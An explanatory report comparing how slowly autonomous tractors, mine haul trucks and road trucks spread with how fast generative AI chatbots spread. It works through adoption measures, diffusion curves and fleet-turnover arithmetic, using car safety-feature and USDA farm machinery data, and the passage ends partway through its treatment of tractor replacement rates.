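# Why autonomy spreads more slowly in farm machinery, mines and trucks than software does on phones, and how far ownership cycles explain it

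## What is being compared, and how adoption is measured

Farm tractors, mine haul trucks and long-distance road trucks are capital equipment, meaning costly machines that a business buys to use in production for many years. For most of their history, they all needed a person in the cab. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have learned to make some of them work without one, first in mines and later in fields and on highways, but in most heavy industries such machines are still a small part of the total. AI software has spread much faster. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within three years ChatGPT and its competitors had reached about half of working-age Americans.

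The usual explanation is that a phone owner can add a program in a minute, while a farmer will not buy a new tractor until the old one is due for replacement. This is partly right, but it is hard to say how much of the difference it explains. Testing it requires clear definitions of "autonomous" and "adoption", which manufacturers, journalists and economists use in several senses.

### The machines and their buyers

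Tractors pull and power other tools, such as cultivators that loosen the soil, planters and drills that sow, and carts that take grain away from a combine harvester. Farmers buy most tractors. Rance-Unger (2026), in *Automation reaches new heights on farm*, reported from a show on the Canadian Prairies that a tractor able to pull the widest seed drills sells for around $850,000 and up, and that few farms have enough land to justify one.

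A haul truck works around the clock in an open-pit mine, carrying rock from the shovel to the crusher or the waste heap and driving back empty. The buyers are a few large mining companies. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) describes a gold mine in Nevada that uses a model from the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu, which carries 290 tonnes.

A road truck pulls a trailer of freight over public highways between warehouses, ports and factories. Its buyer may be a carrier with thousands of trucks or a driver who owns only one. Of the three machines, only the truck does its main work among other people's traffic. Robotics and Automation News attributes the early start of autonomy in mines and on farms largely to their private land, repeated routes and low speeds.

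### Autonomy and driver assistance

From here on, autonomy means that a machine does its task in set conditions with nobody in the cab. People may supervise it from a distance, give it its next destination or stop it. Driver assistance means automation that steers or brakes while a person in the cab stays responsible.

A tractor that follows a satellite signal down the field while the farmer sits at the wheel and watches the planter has driver assistance. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes an autonomous tractor, which tills a field from a map with little human input. The manufacturer AGCO sells the system as a retrofit kit, meaning hardware and software that make a machine already in use autonomous. On a haul truck, traction control is driver assistance because it corrects wheel spin while the driver stays in charge of the truck. An autonomous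 haul truck runs between shovel and crusher under central fleet control with no one in the cab. On a road truck, adaptive cruise control and lane centring are driver assistance because they hold speed and position while the driver supervises. An autonomous road truck takes a trailer from one depot to another along an approved stretch of highway with no one on board.

SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, sorts road vehicles into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE uses "Driver Assistance" only for Level 1, but this report also uses it for Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed together. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart, states that at both levels you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". At Level 3 the vehicle drives itself, but the person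 may have to take over and so must stay in the seat. This report therefore counts only Levels 4 and 5 as autonomous.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses a different test for off-road machines. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), since replaced by a 2019 edition, calls a machine autonomous if it is meant to perform its whole normal operating cycle without an operator's control, and semi-autonomous if a person must take over for some of the tasks. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) does not use SAE's six levels, because farm machines and their functions vary too much, and it classifies functions rather than whole machines. A tractor may be autonomous when it tills and need a driver for everything else, so a count of "autonomous tractors" can include machines that people drive for most of the year.

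### Diffusion and the S-shaped curve

Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) defines it as the process by which individuals and firms adopt a new technology or replace an older one with a newer one. Diffusion is the combined result, over years, of individual buyers' decisions, each of which is called an adoption.

The share of adopters usually traces an S when one plots it against time: slow at first, then steep, then flat as few candidates remain. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

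S(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where S(t) is the share of adopters in year t, K the share at which the curve levels off, b the speed of the climb, and a a constant that moves the curve earlier or later. Half of the eventual adopters have come in by the year −a/b. The climb from 10 to 90 per cent of K takes about 4.4/b years, so a technology with b = 0.4 needs eleven years and one with b = 0.2 needs twenty-two.

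*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reviews the theories that produce an S-shaped adoption curve. In "epidemic" models, firms learn about a technology from firms that already have it, so news travels slowly while there are few users. In "probit" models, every firm knows about the technology, but gains and costs differ between firms, and each adopts when its gain exceeds its cost. Because both kinds of model produce an S-curve, the shape alone cannot show why a technology spreads slowly, though it is often the only evidence available.

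Slow adoption is also normal. The working paper *How do new technologies diffuse* covers 31 technologies and 139 countries over two centuries, and estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years. That lag is how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it takes to spread among the country's farms, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the fast spread of chatbots may need more explaining than the slow spread of autonomous tractors.

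### Four measures of adoption

Claims about how fast a technology is spreading usually rest on one of four numbers. The share of users who have tried it includes people or firms that tried it only once. The share of new sales covers only this year's purchases. The share of the installed stock covers all machines of a kind now in use, whatever their age. The share of work done is measured in hours, hectares or tonnes.

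An invented case shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a region has 1,000 farms with four tractors each, 4,000 in all. Tractors last twenty years, so farmers buy 200 new ones a year. An autonomous model comes on the market and takes 10 per cent of sales in its first year, 25 per cent in its second and 50 per cent in its third: 20, 50 and 100 tractors. Some farms buy one and many more borrow one for a week, so that 400 farms have tried it. Every tractor in the region works 500 hours a year, but the autonomous ones can only till without a driver, which accounts for 200 of their hours. At the end of the third year, with hours taken at their yearly rate, the region looks like this:

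| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Farms that have tried an autonomous tractor | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| New tractors sold this year that are autonomous | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Installed stock that is autonomous | 170 of 4,000 | 4.25% |
| Tractor hours worked with an empty cab | 34,000 of 2,000,000 | 1.7% |

The same figures could support calling this a revolution or a minor change, depending on whether one looks at new sales or at all the tractors in use. Even if every tractor sold from the fourth year on were autonomous, the region would need a little over nine more years for half its stock to be autonomous. Retrofit kits can raise the stock share without changing the share of new sales. If dealers fitted them to 400 of the older tractors, the stock share would rise to 14.25 per cent.

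Autonomous machines' share of work can also exceed their share of stock. If ten of a mine's hundred haul trucks are autonomous and run 7,000 hours a year against 5,000 for the rest, they account for between 13 and 14 per cent of the hours. Press reports often give only a count of machines instead of any of the four measures. Singh reports 3,832 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2025, 84 per cent more than a year before, but calculating their share would also require the number of other haul trucks.

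Software raises a similar problem, because the adopter may be a worker or a firm. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and that 24 per cent of businesses used AI that October. Comin and Mestieri point out that the usual statistics count a company as an adopter even if only one worker uses the technology. Many workers may also use a technology for very little of their work. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about a quarter of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2024, but that it assisted between 1 and 5 per cent of work hours.

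Comparing chatbot users with the installed stock of tractors sets the most generous of the four measures against one of the strictest. This mismatch explains part of the gap between software and machines, and is a reason to be wary of any single ratio. It cannot explain all of the gap, since driverless machines have a small share in most heavy industries even when measured by work done. The comparison is also complicated because chatbots are both consumer goods and technologies that producers buy. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) leaves out consumer goods because the two spread for different reasons.

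### The starting date

Comparing how fast technologies spread requires a start date for each. According to Singh, the Chilean copper company Codelco introduced autonomous haul trucks in 2008, four years after it began using semi-autonomous loaders underground. Chatbots became popular in late 2022. Measured from 2008 and 2022, the trucks have had eighteen years to spread and the chatbots four, so adoption of the trucks looks very slow.

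Work on both technologies began before these dates. Driverless trucks drew on earlier work in robotics and satellite positioning, and chatbots on decades of research into neural networks. Historians of technology distinguish invention, the first proof that a thing can be done, from innovation, its first commercial use, and diffusion, its wider spread. Arnulf Grübler uses nuclear power as an example. Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor showed in 1942 that a controlled chain reaction was possible, a commercial power station followed in 1958, and some forty years later more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity. An analyst can measure adoption time from any of these points.

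The choice of start date changes the results. In 1984, 25 per cent of American workers used a computer at work. Bick and colleagues count that as year three, because they date computers from IBM's personal computer in 1981. They chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT, and they note that starting in 1977, when three popular computers went on sale, would make the spread of computers look slower. Esposito and Zhang do start in 1977, and they date generative AI from GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. This makes generative AI nearly four years older than it is in Bick and colleagues' comparison, and its spread at work then looks much like that of the internet. Calling GPT-2 a usable product seems generous, since few people outside research ever used it, but starting in 2022 also has a weakness, because it counts only from the moment generative AI became successful.

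The problem is worse for machines, because each kind has a different start date. Hall describes Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. The seed reached some areas later than others because suppliers had to adapt it to each area first. Once it was available, expected profit and scale explained much of how fast farmers adopted it. On a logistic curve, the start date and the rate of adoption are separate parameters with different causes. Autonomous tractors started late. As recently as September 2026, *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) profiled Quint Pottinger, who plants 2,000 acres in Kentucky with a retrofit kit. Measuring tractor adoption from 2008, because mines had driverless trucks by then, would make a late start look like slow adoption.

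One way round the problem is to compare technologies at the same level of use instead of the same age, as *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) does for European internet and AI users. Another is to count the years a technology takes to get from one level of use to another, say from 10 to 50 per cent. Neither method helps much with a machine that has not yet reached 10 per cent.

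### Three explanations

Three explanations for the slowness of machines are in circulation:

1. Slow replacement: owners keep machines for many years, so even a technology that everybody wants enters the installed stock only as old machines leave it.
2. Poor returns: autonomy does not yet save or earn enough, for most owners, to cover what it costs.
3. Incomplete machines: autonomous machines cannot yet do the whole job, so a person has to be there anyway.

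Slow replacement, poor returns and incomplete machines can all delay adoption at once, in different proportions in a mine and on a farm, but evidence can tell them apart. If slow replacement is the main cause, autonomous models should take a large share of new sales while the installed stock lags behind, and owners who cannot yet justify a new machine should be keen on retrofit kits. If poor returns are the main cause, autonomous models should take a small share of new sales, and the buyers should be those with expensive operators and machines that run many hours a year. If the machines are incomplete, owners who already have them should be using them without a driver for only part of the work, as in the invented region above.

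Trade reports rarely mention the age of the machines. In December 2026, FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) listed high prices, poor rural connectivity and sceptical farmers as obstacles. The omission is weak evidence that age doesn't matter, since people explaining why a product isn't selling tend to name things the seller might fix, and nobody can change a tractor's age. High prices clearly belong under poor returns. Connectivity could go under any heading except replacement, because a tractor that needs a signal cannot work alone where there is none, and a farmer who puts up a mast has added to the price.

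## Consumer software: new abilities on a device people already own

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, most Americans already owned a device that could run it. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of adults owned a smartphone in early 2021 and 90 per cent in September 2023. Bick and colleagues note that nearly 97 per cent of people aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access in 2022. People had bought their phones, laptops and connections for other purposes, so trying a chatbot took a few minutes and no money.

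### Why an app spreads quickly

A software company spends heavily to write a program and almost nothing to supply it to one more user. Chatbots are a partial exception because the company pays for the computing power behind every answer, but nobody has to build or deliver anything for each new user. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI was reporting more than 300 million weekly users.

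A trial is also free and easy to undo, since someone who dislikes a chatbot can close the tab. When a purchase is hard to reverse, a buyer can gain by waiting for the product to get better or cheaper, which economists call the value of waiting. Waiting brings no such gain with a free app, because trying this year's version doesn't stop anyone from using next year's.

Improvements then arrive without a purchase. Apple released iOS 26, a new version of the iPhone's operating system, on 15 September 2025. It was running on 66 per cent of iPhones after 150 days, according to Apple's figures in 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026), and on 79 per cent by 7 June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). Apple counts only phones that used its App Store on the day, so it leaves out unused ones. The figures are also a poor measure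 of demand. One commenter on the MacRumors report complained of daily prompts on the lock screen and said that parents and friends had updated by accident.

Mistakes also usually do little harm, as when a clumsy email draft wastes a minute of its author's time. Where errors do more harm, people use the software less than their work would suggest. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives the example of medical secretaries and administrative assistants, who handle sensitive records. Only 16.8 per cent of them use AI at work, against a predicted 61 per cent. People also use AI less than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance.

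Finally, an employee can start using a chatbot in a browser without asking anybody, which isn't possible with a haul truck. Many seem to do so against instructions. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* cites a news report that nearly half of American employees use AI tools that their employers have banned. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, recalls that in the early 2010s employees who were frustrated with their firms' document systems signed up for Box on their own and brought it to work.

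### What the Real-Time Population Survey measures

The Real-Time Population Survey, the source of Bick, Blandin and Deming's figures, has run since 2020 and has tracked individuals' use of generative AI since 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. Each quarter about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answer online. Qualtrics, a survey company, recruits them from a panel of some 15 million people who take surveys for small payments, and targets its invitations so that the sample resembles the country in age, sex, education, income and region. The economists then weight the answers to correct the remaining imbalances.

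An online panel may attract people who are comfortable with technology, which would push the figures up. To check for this, Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27 per cent of Pew's respondents under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29 per cent who reported using it in the Real-Time Population Survey that August and November. The dates and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a large bias.

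The survey first defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. People who have not heard of it, about a quarter of the sample in 2024, skip the remaining questions. Employed people are then asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and whether they use it outside the job. People without a job get a single question. Anyone who answers yes to any of these counts as a user, however little they use it. Nearly one in five of the 2024 users had not used it in the previous week. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) finds that nearly 90 per cent of users now use it weekly, though only a quarter use it every day. It also notes that such surveys may miss AI inside other programs, such as autocomplete, because people don't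 think of it as generative AI.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), Bick and colleagues put use for any purpose at 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period use at work rose from 33.3 to 45.2 per cent of employed adults, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026) has the figures for private use, the larger of the two. The last five quarters look like this:

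| Quarter | Any use, ages 18–64 | At work, employed adults | Outside work, ages 18–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 48.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 49.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 51.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 54.8% |

These levels are higher than those in the economists' early working paper, which put overall use in late 2024 at about 40 per cent. The version Bick and colleagues published in 2026 gives 45 per cent for the same period.

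Even on the lower estimate, generative AI spread faster than the PC or the internet. Bick and colleagues calculate that it reached almost 40 per cent of working-age Americans two years after its first mass-market product, a level the internet took about five years to reach and the PC about twelve. The lead over the PC came almost entirely from private use. At work, the early estimate for generative AI was 27 per cent, close to the PC's 25 per cent in 1984. Outside work, 34 per cent used it, compared with the 5 per cent who used a computer at home in 1984.

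Bick and colleagues think cost is one likely reason. In 1984, a household that wanted a computer had to buy an expensive machine, while an office worker used one that the employer had paid for. This fits the adoption pattern, since generative AI spread faster than the computer had in home use. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a home computer in 1984 also had fewer uses than a chatbot has now.

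### The phone had to spread first

The comparison favours chatbots because it begins in 2022, after Americans had spent decades buying the computers, internet connections and phones needed to use them. A phone is a durable good, and a phone app can reach only people who own a phone. Pew's first survey of smartphone ownership, in May 2011, found that 35 per cent of American adults had one. The share passed half in early 2013, reached 77 per cent in late 2016 and has been 91 per cent since 2024.

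Comparing the two technologies at the same level of use removes some of the distortion. Smartphones took about three years, from early 2012 to early 2015, to go from 45 to 62 per cent of adults, and generative AI took 21 months. The true gap may be narrower, because Pew's smartphone figures include people over 65, who adopted more slowly, and measure ownership rather than use. Smartphones were not far behind chatbots, even though each new owner had to buy one.

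A durable good can spread that fast when people are already replacing something similar every few years. In May 2011, 83 per cent of American adults had a cellphone of some kind, so most future smartphone owners had an older phone to replace. People still replace phones quickly, though less quickly than before. Assurant's *Mobile Trade-In and Upgrade Industry Trends* (2026) gives the average age of phones that Americans traded in during the second quarter of 2026 as 3.96 years. For iPhones it was 4.03 years, the first time Assurant had seen it pass four. These phones still had some trade-in value, and many go on to a second owner, so a phone's full life is longer. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Replacement Rate / Cycle Forecast by 88 Countries* puts the share of the installed stock that new phones replaced in 2024 at 23.7 per cent worldwide, which implies a cycle of a little over four years,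 close to Assurant's figure.

Software that any recent phone can run spreads faster than AI that needs new hardware. iOS 26 reached 66 per cent of iPhones in 150 days. At TechInsights' replacement rate, a feature found only on new phones would reach about 10 per cent of phones in that time, even if every new phone had it. Few AI features that depend on a phone's own hardware spread even that fast. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) counts 36 per cent of the phones shipped in 2025 as capable of generative AI. At the 2024 replacement rate, those phones would have replaced only 8 or 9 per cent of the phones in use that year.

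Slow replacement is only part of the explanation, because buyers do not seem to want these phones for their AI. Counterpoint concludes that generative AI has yet to give consumers a compelling reason to upgrade. Its *Apple Has Shipped Over 450 million Apple Intelligence-Capable iPhones* (2026) notes that the iPhone 17 outperformed its predecessor while the improved Siri assistant that Apple had promised in 2024 was still missing. One reason may be that a chatbot running on a company's servers works just as well on an old phone, so people have little reason to buy a new one with AI built in.

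### Firms are slow with nothing to replace

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of workers were using generative AI for their jobs. Most office workers already have a computer, and a subscription costs little next to a salary, so the gap suggests that the need to replace equipment is not all that slows the spread of technology.

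Part of that gap arises because the first figure counts a firm with five employees the same as one with fifty thousand, so the share of firms using AI can stay low while most people work for a firm that uses it. Allen cites an estimate, from a survey of senior leaders, that 78 per cent of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted AI. The surveys also differ in their questions and respondents, and a manager may not know what staff do in their browsers.

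Counting people instead of firms doesn't show how much a firm uses the software once it has it. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked businesses about this in its district, which covers Arkansas and parts of six neighbouring states. *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that in 34 per cent of firms a small share of employees used AI tools regularly. Another 25 per cent were testing the tools without regular use, and 11 per cent had not adopted them. This was three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and some firms were already reporting real savings. One law firm estimated that AI saved each of its lawyers two to three hours a week.

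The bank asked firms with limited or no adoption why. The most common answer, at 38 per cent, was a lack of skills, data or technical infrastructure. The next, at 34 per cent, was that the tools were not yet useful for the business. A banker worried about weak controls and about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A non-profit organisation blamed its budget and an older workforce. The survey covers only one region, and firms may give the reasons that sound most respectable, but the age of their equipment seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. The missing skills and data are a form of complementary investment, which is spending on things like training, networks and procedures without which the technology is of little use. The second answer implies that the tools bring poor returns or cannot yet do the job.

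Individual workers run into similar limits after first trying AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow": at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but fewer than 3 per cent of work tasks are done with AI by a majority of workers. Workers with at least six months' experience use it for more of their tasks, which the economists read as a sign that learning to use it takes an initial effort that then serves more uses. So even free software takes time to learn, and a firm must spend that time on every employee it trains. In Stanford's monitor, which also surveys executives in seven countries, only 4 per cent of firms, on balance, expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years.

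Firms' slowness to adopt new technology matters for machines too, because mining companies, hauliers and most farms are businesses. A mine that buys autonomous trucks has to train people, change procedures and satisfy itself that the system is safe, as a bank does with a chatbot. It would face that delay even if it had no old trucks to replace. The delay is probably longer for a machine that can injure someone.

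### The counterpart of an app

A chatbot adds an ability to a phone people already own. Its counterpart is something that does the same for a machine the owner already has, such as a retrofit kit, or new software for a tractor that left the factory with suitable sensors and controls. The usual comparison, between a chatbot and a new autonomous tractor, confuses an addition with the machine it is added to. A new tractor is better compared with the smartphone itself, which people had to buy and which took years to reach most of them.

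A kit shares the app's main advantage, which is that the owner has already paid for the machine it runs on. Like an app, it may also improve through remote software updates from the manufacturer. But somebody has to build and install each kit, the farmer cannot try it for free, and a mistake in the field can wreck an implement or hurt a bystander. On a large farm or in a mine, several people have to agree to the purchase.

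Owners can add a retrofit kit without waiting for an old machine to wear out, but most of the other obstacles remain. Slow sales of kits would therefore suggest that poor returns or incomplete machines, rather than the age of existing machines, are slowing adoption.

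## How long machines are kept: ownership period, service life and fleet turnover

The longer old machines stay in use, the more they can delay a new technology. People in the trade give very different answers about how long that is, and the answers can differ because some people describe how long an owner keeps a machine and others how long a machine can last. A dealer may report that his customers replace their tractors every five years, while one of their neighbours still drives a tractor from the 1980s.

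### One tractor on three farms

A large grain farm buys a hypothetical tractor new in 2000, runs it for 800 hours a year and trades it in after five years. A dairy farm buys it from the dealer and runs it for 400 hours a year for eight years. A cattle farm then keeps it for twelve years and uses it for about 100 hours a year, mostly to move hay, until the gearbox fails in 2025 and the farm sells it for scrap.

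The tractor's service life, the time from manufacture to scrapping through all its owners, was 25 years. An ownership period is the time one owner keeps a machine before selling or scrapping it, and this tractor had three, of five, eight and twelve years. The grain farm's ownership cycle, the repeating sequence of buying, using and replacing a machine, was five years long. When the farm began a new cycle in 2005, its old tractor passed to a second owner and stayed in the country's stock.

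The accounting life is the number of years over which an owner spreads the purchase price in its books. If all three farms had used seven years, the grain farm would have sold the tractor with two years of cost still to write off, and the cattle farm would have driven it for five years after its book value reached zero. Loan terms are no better a guide to how long a machine will run. *Grit in the Grease* (2025), from Farmer Mac, a company that buys loans from farm lenders, puts the average term of a machinery loan at under 40 months in mid-2025, down from a peak of more than 50.

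Average age covers all the machines in use, including those on their second or third farm. If farmers buy one such tractor every year and each passes through the same three farms over 25 years, 25 are in use at any time and their average age is 12.5 years. The five still on the grain farms that bought them new have an average age of 2.5 years.

Average age is half the service life only when sales are steady and all machines last equally long. An article from AAPEX, a trade show for the car-parts industry, gives the average age of battery-electric cars as 3.7 years. They are young because most were bought recently, so the figure can't be used to estimate how long they will last.

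### Turnover arithmetic

Suppose buyers purchase s new machines every year and each machine lasts exactly L years. The installed stock is then s × L machines, and new machines replace 1/L of it each year. With a service life of 25 years, this replacement rate is 4 per cent.

Now suppose that every machine sold from year 0 onwards is autonomous. After t years buyers have taken s × t of them, and as long as t is no more than L, none has reached the scrapyard. The autonomous share of the stock is therefore

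(s × t) / (s × L) = t / L.

If machines last 25 years, a fifth of the stock is autonomous after five years and half after 12.5 years. If they last five years, half is autonomous after 2.5 years.

A new technology never takes all sales at once, so suppose instead that the autonomous share of sales rises evenly from 0 to 100 per cent over ten years. The stock consists of the last L years' sales, so its autonomous share is the average autonomous share of sales over those years.

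If machines last 25 years (L = 25) and buyers take s machines a year, half the stock is 12.5s machines. During the ten years in which the autonomous share of sales climbs to 100%, buyers take 10s machines, of which half on average, or 5s, are autonomous. Every machine sold after that is autonomous, so the number of autonomous machines in year t is 5s + (t − 10)s, or (t − 5)s. This reaches half the stock when t is 17.5.

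When L is 5, the first autonomous machines wear out while the autonomous share of sales is still rising, so the count must exclude them. The machines in use in year t were sold between years t − 5 and t, when the autonomous share of sales rose from (t − 5)/10 to t/10. The autonomous share of machines in use is the average over that period, (t − 2.5)/10, which reaches one half when t is 7.5.

In both cases, half the stock is autonomous after L/2 + R/2 years, where L is the machine's service life and R is the number of years the climb takes. For the 25-year machine, service life accounts for 12.5 of the 17.5 years and the climb for 5. For the five-year machine, the climb accounts for 5 of the 7.5 years. The climb depends on what buyers choose when they buy, not on the old machines. If the autonomous share of sales stops at 10 per cent, the autonomous share of the stock will stop there too,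 whether the machines last five years or fifty.

Autonomous machines do a larger share of the work than their share of the stock, because owners use new machines most. In the invented stock of 25 tractors, the five on grain farms work a total of 4,000 hours a year, the eight on dairy farms 3,200 and the twelve on cattle farms 1,200. If every new tractor is autonomous from year 0, then after five years autonomous tractors are 20 per cent of the stock and do 48 per cent of the hours. They pass half the hours six months later, seven years before they are half the stock. With the ten-year climb in sales, they pass half the hours after about 11 years and become half the stock after 17.5.

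Real fleets also concentrate their work in a few machines. Laura Haffner, whose company harvests grain for farms from Texas to North Dakota, explains in Michigan Public's *Squeezed by a tough economy, many farmers are relying on decades-old machinery* (2026) that some farm machines work only a few weeks a year. A contractor's combine that follows the harvest across several states works much more than that. But autonomy's share of the hours can also be smaller than its share of the machines, as in the invented region described earlier, if autonomous machines can do only some jobs alone.

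### Cars: average age, survival and ownership

The best data are for cars, because owners must register them. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counts 289 million cars and light trucks in use in the United States, with an average age of 12.8 years. That average has risen by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to the National Safety Council. In 2024 owners registered more than 16 million new vehicles, about 5.5 per cent of the fleet, and scrapped 4.5 per cent, so the fleet grew. Dividing the fleet by new registrations gives a service life of 18 years, and dividing it by the number scrapped gives 22, so a typical American car lasts around 20 years.

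If every car lasted exactly twenty years and sales were steady, the average age would be ten. The actual average is higher partly because some cars last for decades. A survival curve shows this variation by giving the share of machines built in one year that are still in use at each age.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a non-profit that analyses American insurance data, uses registrations to estimate how long cars survive. Registrations for a given model year usually peak when the cars are a year old. From then on, the institute calculates the share of cars that disappear between one age and the next, averaged over thirty years of records. It multiplies the surviving shares together to estimate how many cars remain at each age. Losses have slowed a little with each model year, and the institute assumes they will keep slowing.

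Variation in service life slows turnover. If every car lasted exactly 22 years, half the fleet would have a new feature 11 years after it became standard on all new cars. If owners instead scrapped 4.5 per cent of cars a year regardless of age, the average life would be the same, but reaching half would take more than 15 years, because some of the scrapped cars would already have the feature. Real cars fall between the two cases, since owners scrap few young cars and many old ones.

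Ownership periods are much shorter than service lives. Jin, Lazar and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes You Hold on to That Old Car?*, tracked American families' cars through a survey of the same households every two years. The average car was 9.6 years old and had been with its family for about six years, so it was already three or four years old when the family got it. By the next survey, families had kept 59 per cent of the cars, replaced 31 per cent and got rid of 10 per cent without replacing them.

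Families no longer had 41 per cent of the cars after two years, which implies an average ownership period of about five years, roughly a quarter of a car's life. The six years that cars had already spent with the family is longer because a survey is more likely to include cars that families keep for a long time. The five-year estimate is rough because the survey did not number the cars. The researchers recognised each one by details such as its owner, make and model year, so a family that misremembered the model year would have appeared to buy a different car.

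### How car safety features spread

The clearest measured case of turnover is the spread of safety features through the American car fleet. Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) tracks each feature from its first appearance on a few models, mostly luxury ones, and predicts when 95 per cent of registered vehicles will have it. It uses records from 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers paid for optional features.

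| Feature | First offered | New models with it as standard, 2023 | Registered vehicles that have it, 2023 | Predicted year for 95% of registered vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear cameras | 2002 | 98% | 57% | 2040 |
| Front automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 78% | 28% | 2045 |
| Lane departure warning | 2005 | 65% | 28% | 2045 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 52% | 30% | 2045 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 23% | 5% | after 2050 |

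The gap between the table's third and fourth columns is only a rough measure of lag, because the table compares models with vehicles and counts a model that sells badly as much as a popular one. The institute expects automatic emergency braking to go from 28 per cent of vehicles in 2023 to 51 per cent in 2028, or 4.6 percentage points a year. Fleet turnover would give a similar rate of about 4.8 points a year, since new vehicles are about 5.5 per cent of the fleet each year and nearly nine in ten new models offered the feature in 2023.

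Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, shows how much of the delay comes from old cars. Carmakers introduced it in 1995, and American law has required it on new light vehicles since September 2011. By 2023 it was standard or optional on 80 per cent of registered vehicles, and the institute predicts 95 per cent in 2034. Reaching that level would take 39 years, 16 before the law took effect and 23 spent mostly waiting for older cars to leave the road. Turnover therefore accounts for more than half the time even for a feature required by law, and no law requires anyone to buy an autonomous tractor.

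Of the features in the table, lane centring is the closest to autonomy, though it is driver assistance, and old cars explain less of its slow spread. In 2023 more than half of new models offered it, mostly as an option. It was available on 12 per cent of registered vehicles but fitted to only 5 per cent, so most owners who could have had it did without. The institute's 2025 update, cited by the National Safety Council, forecasts that 24 per cent of registered vehicles will have it in 2029, against 55 per cent for automatic emergency braking.

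The forecast dates for reaching 95 per cent have been fairly stable. F&I and Showroom's *Advanced Car Safety Tech Will Roll Out Gradually* reported an earlier set in which automatic emergency braking reached 95 per cent in 2045, the same year as in the 2024 version. The date for rear cameras has moved from 2039 to 2040, and the dates for blind spot monitoring and lane departure warning have moved from 2043 to 2045. The last few per cent are the most uncertain because some people keep old cars as collectors' items. Cars with good collision avoidance also stay on the road longer, which could slow fleet turnover, although the institute found that small changes in the scrapping rate made little difference.

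### Tractors and combines: testing the 4 per cent claim

Kanicki (2016) explains in *How Old is the U.S. Fleet of Farm Tractors?* that no one knows the average age of American tractors with any certainty, because farmers do not have to register them and few records follow a tractor after its first owner sells it. The best substitute is the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) census, taken every five years, which counts the machines on farms and lists separately those built in the previous five years.

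The census provides a test of a common trade claim. Precision Farming Dealer's *Is this the end of the Iron Era?* describes the replacement cycle for farm equipment as "well-documented to be about 4% annually" and treats that rate as a cap on long-run sales growth. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture*, and the last two are calculated from the 2022 and 2017 counts.

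| Machine | On farms in 2022 | Built 2018–2022 | New machines per year, share of stock | Machines leaving farms per year, share of 2017 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tractors | 3,784,743 | 440,828 | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| Tractors of 100 horsepower or more | 1,252,844 | 153,129 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Combines | 298,301 | 39,455 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Cotton pickers and strippers | 16,153 | 2,884 | 3.6% | 5.4% |

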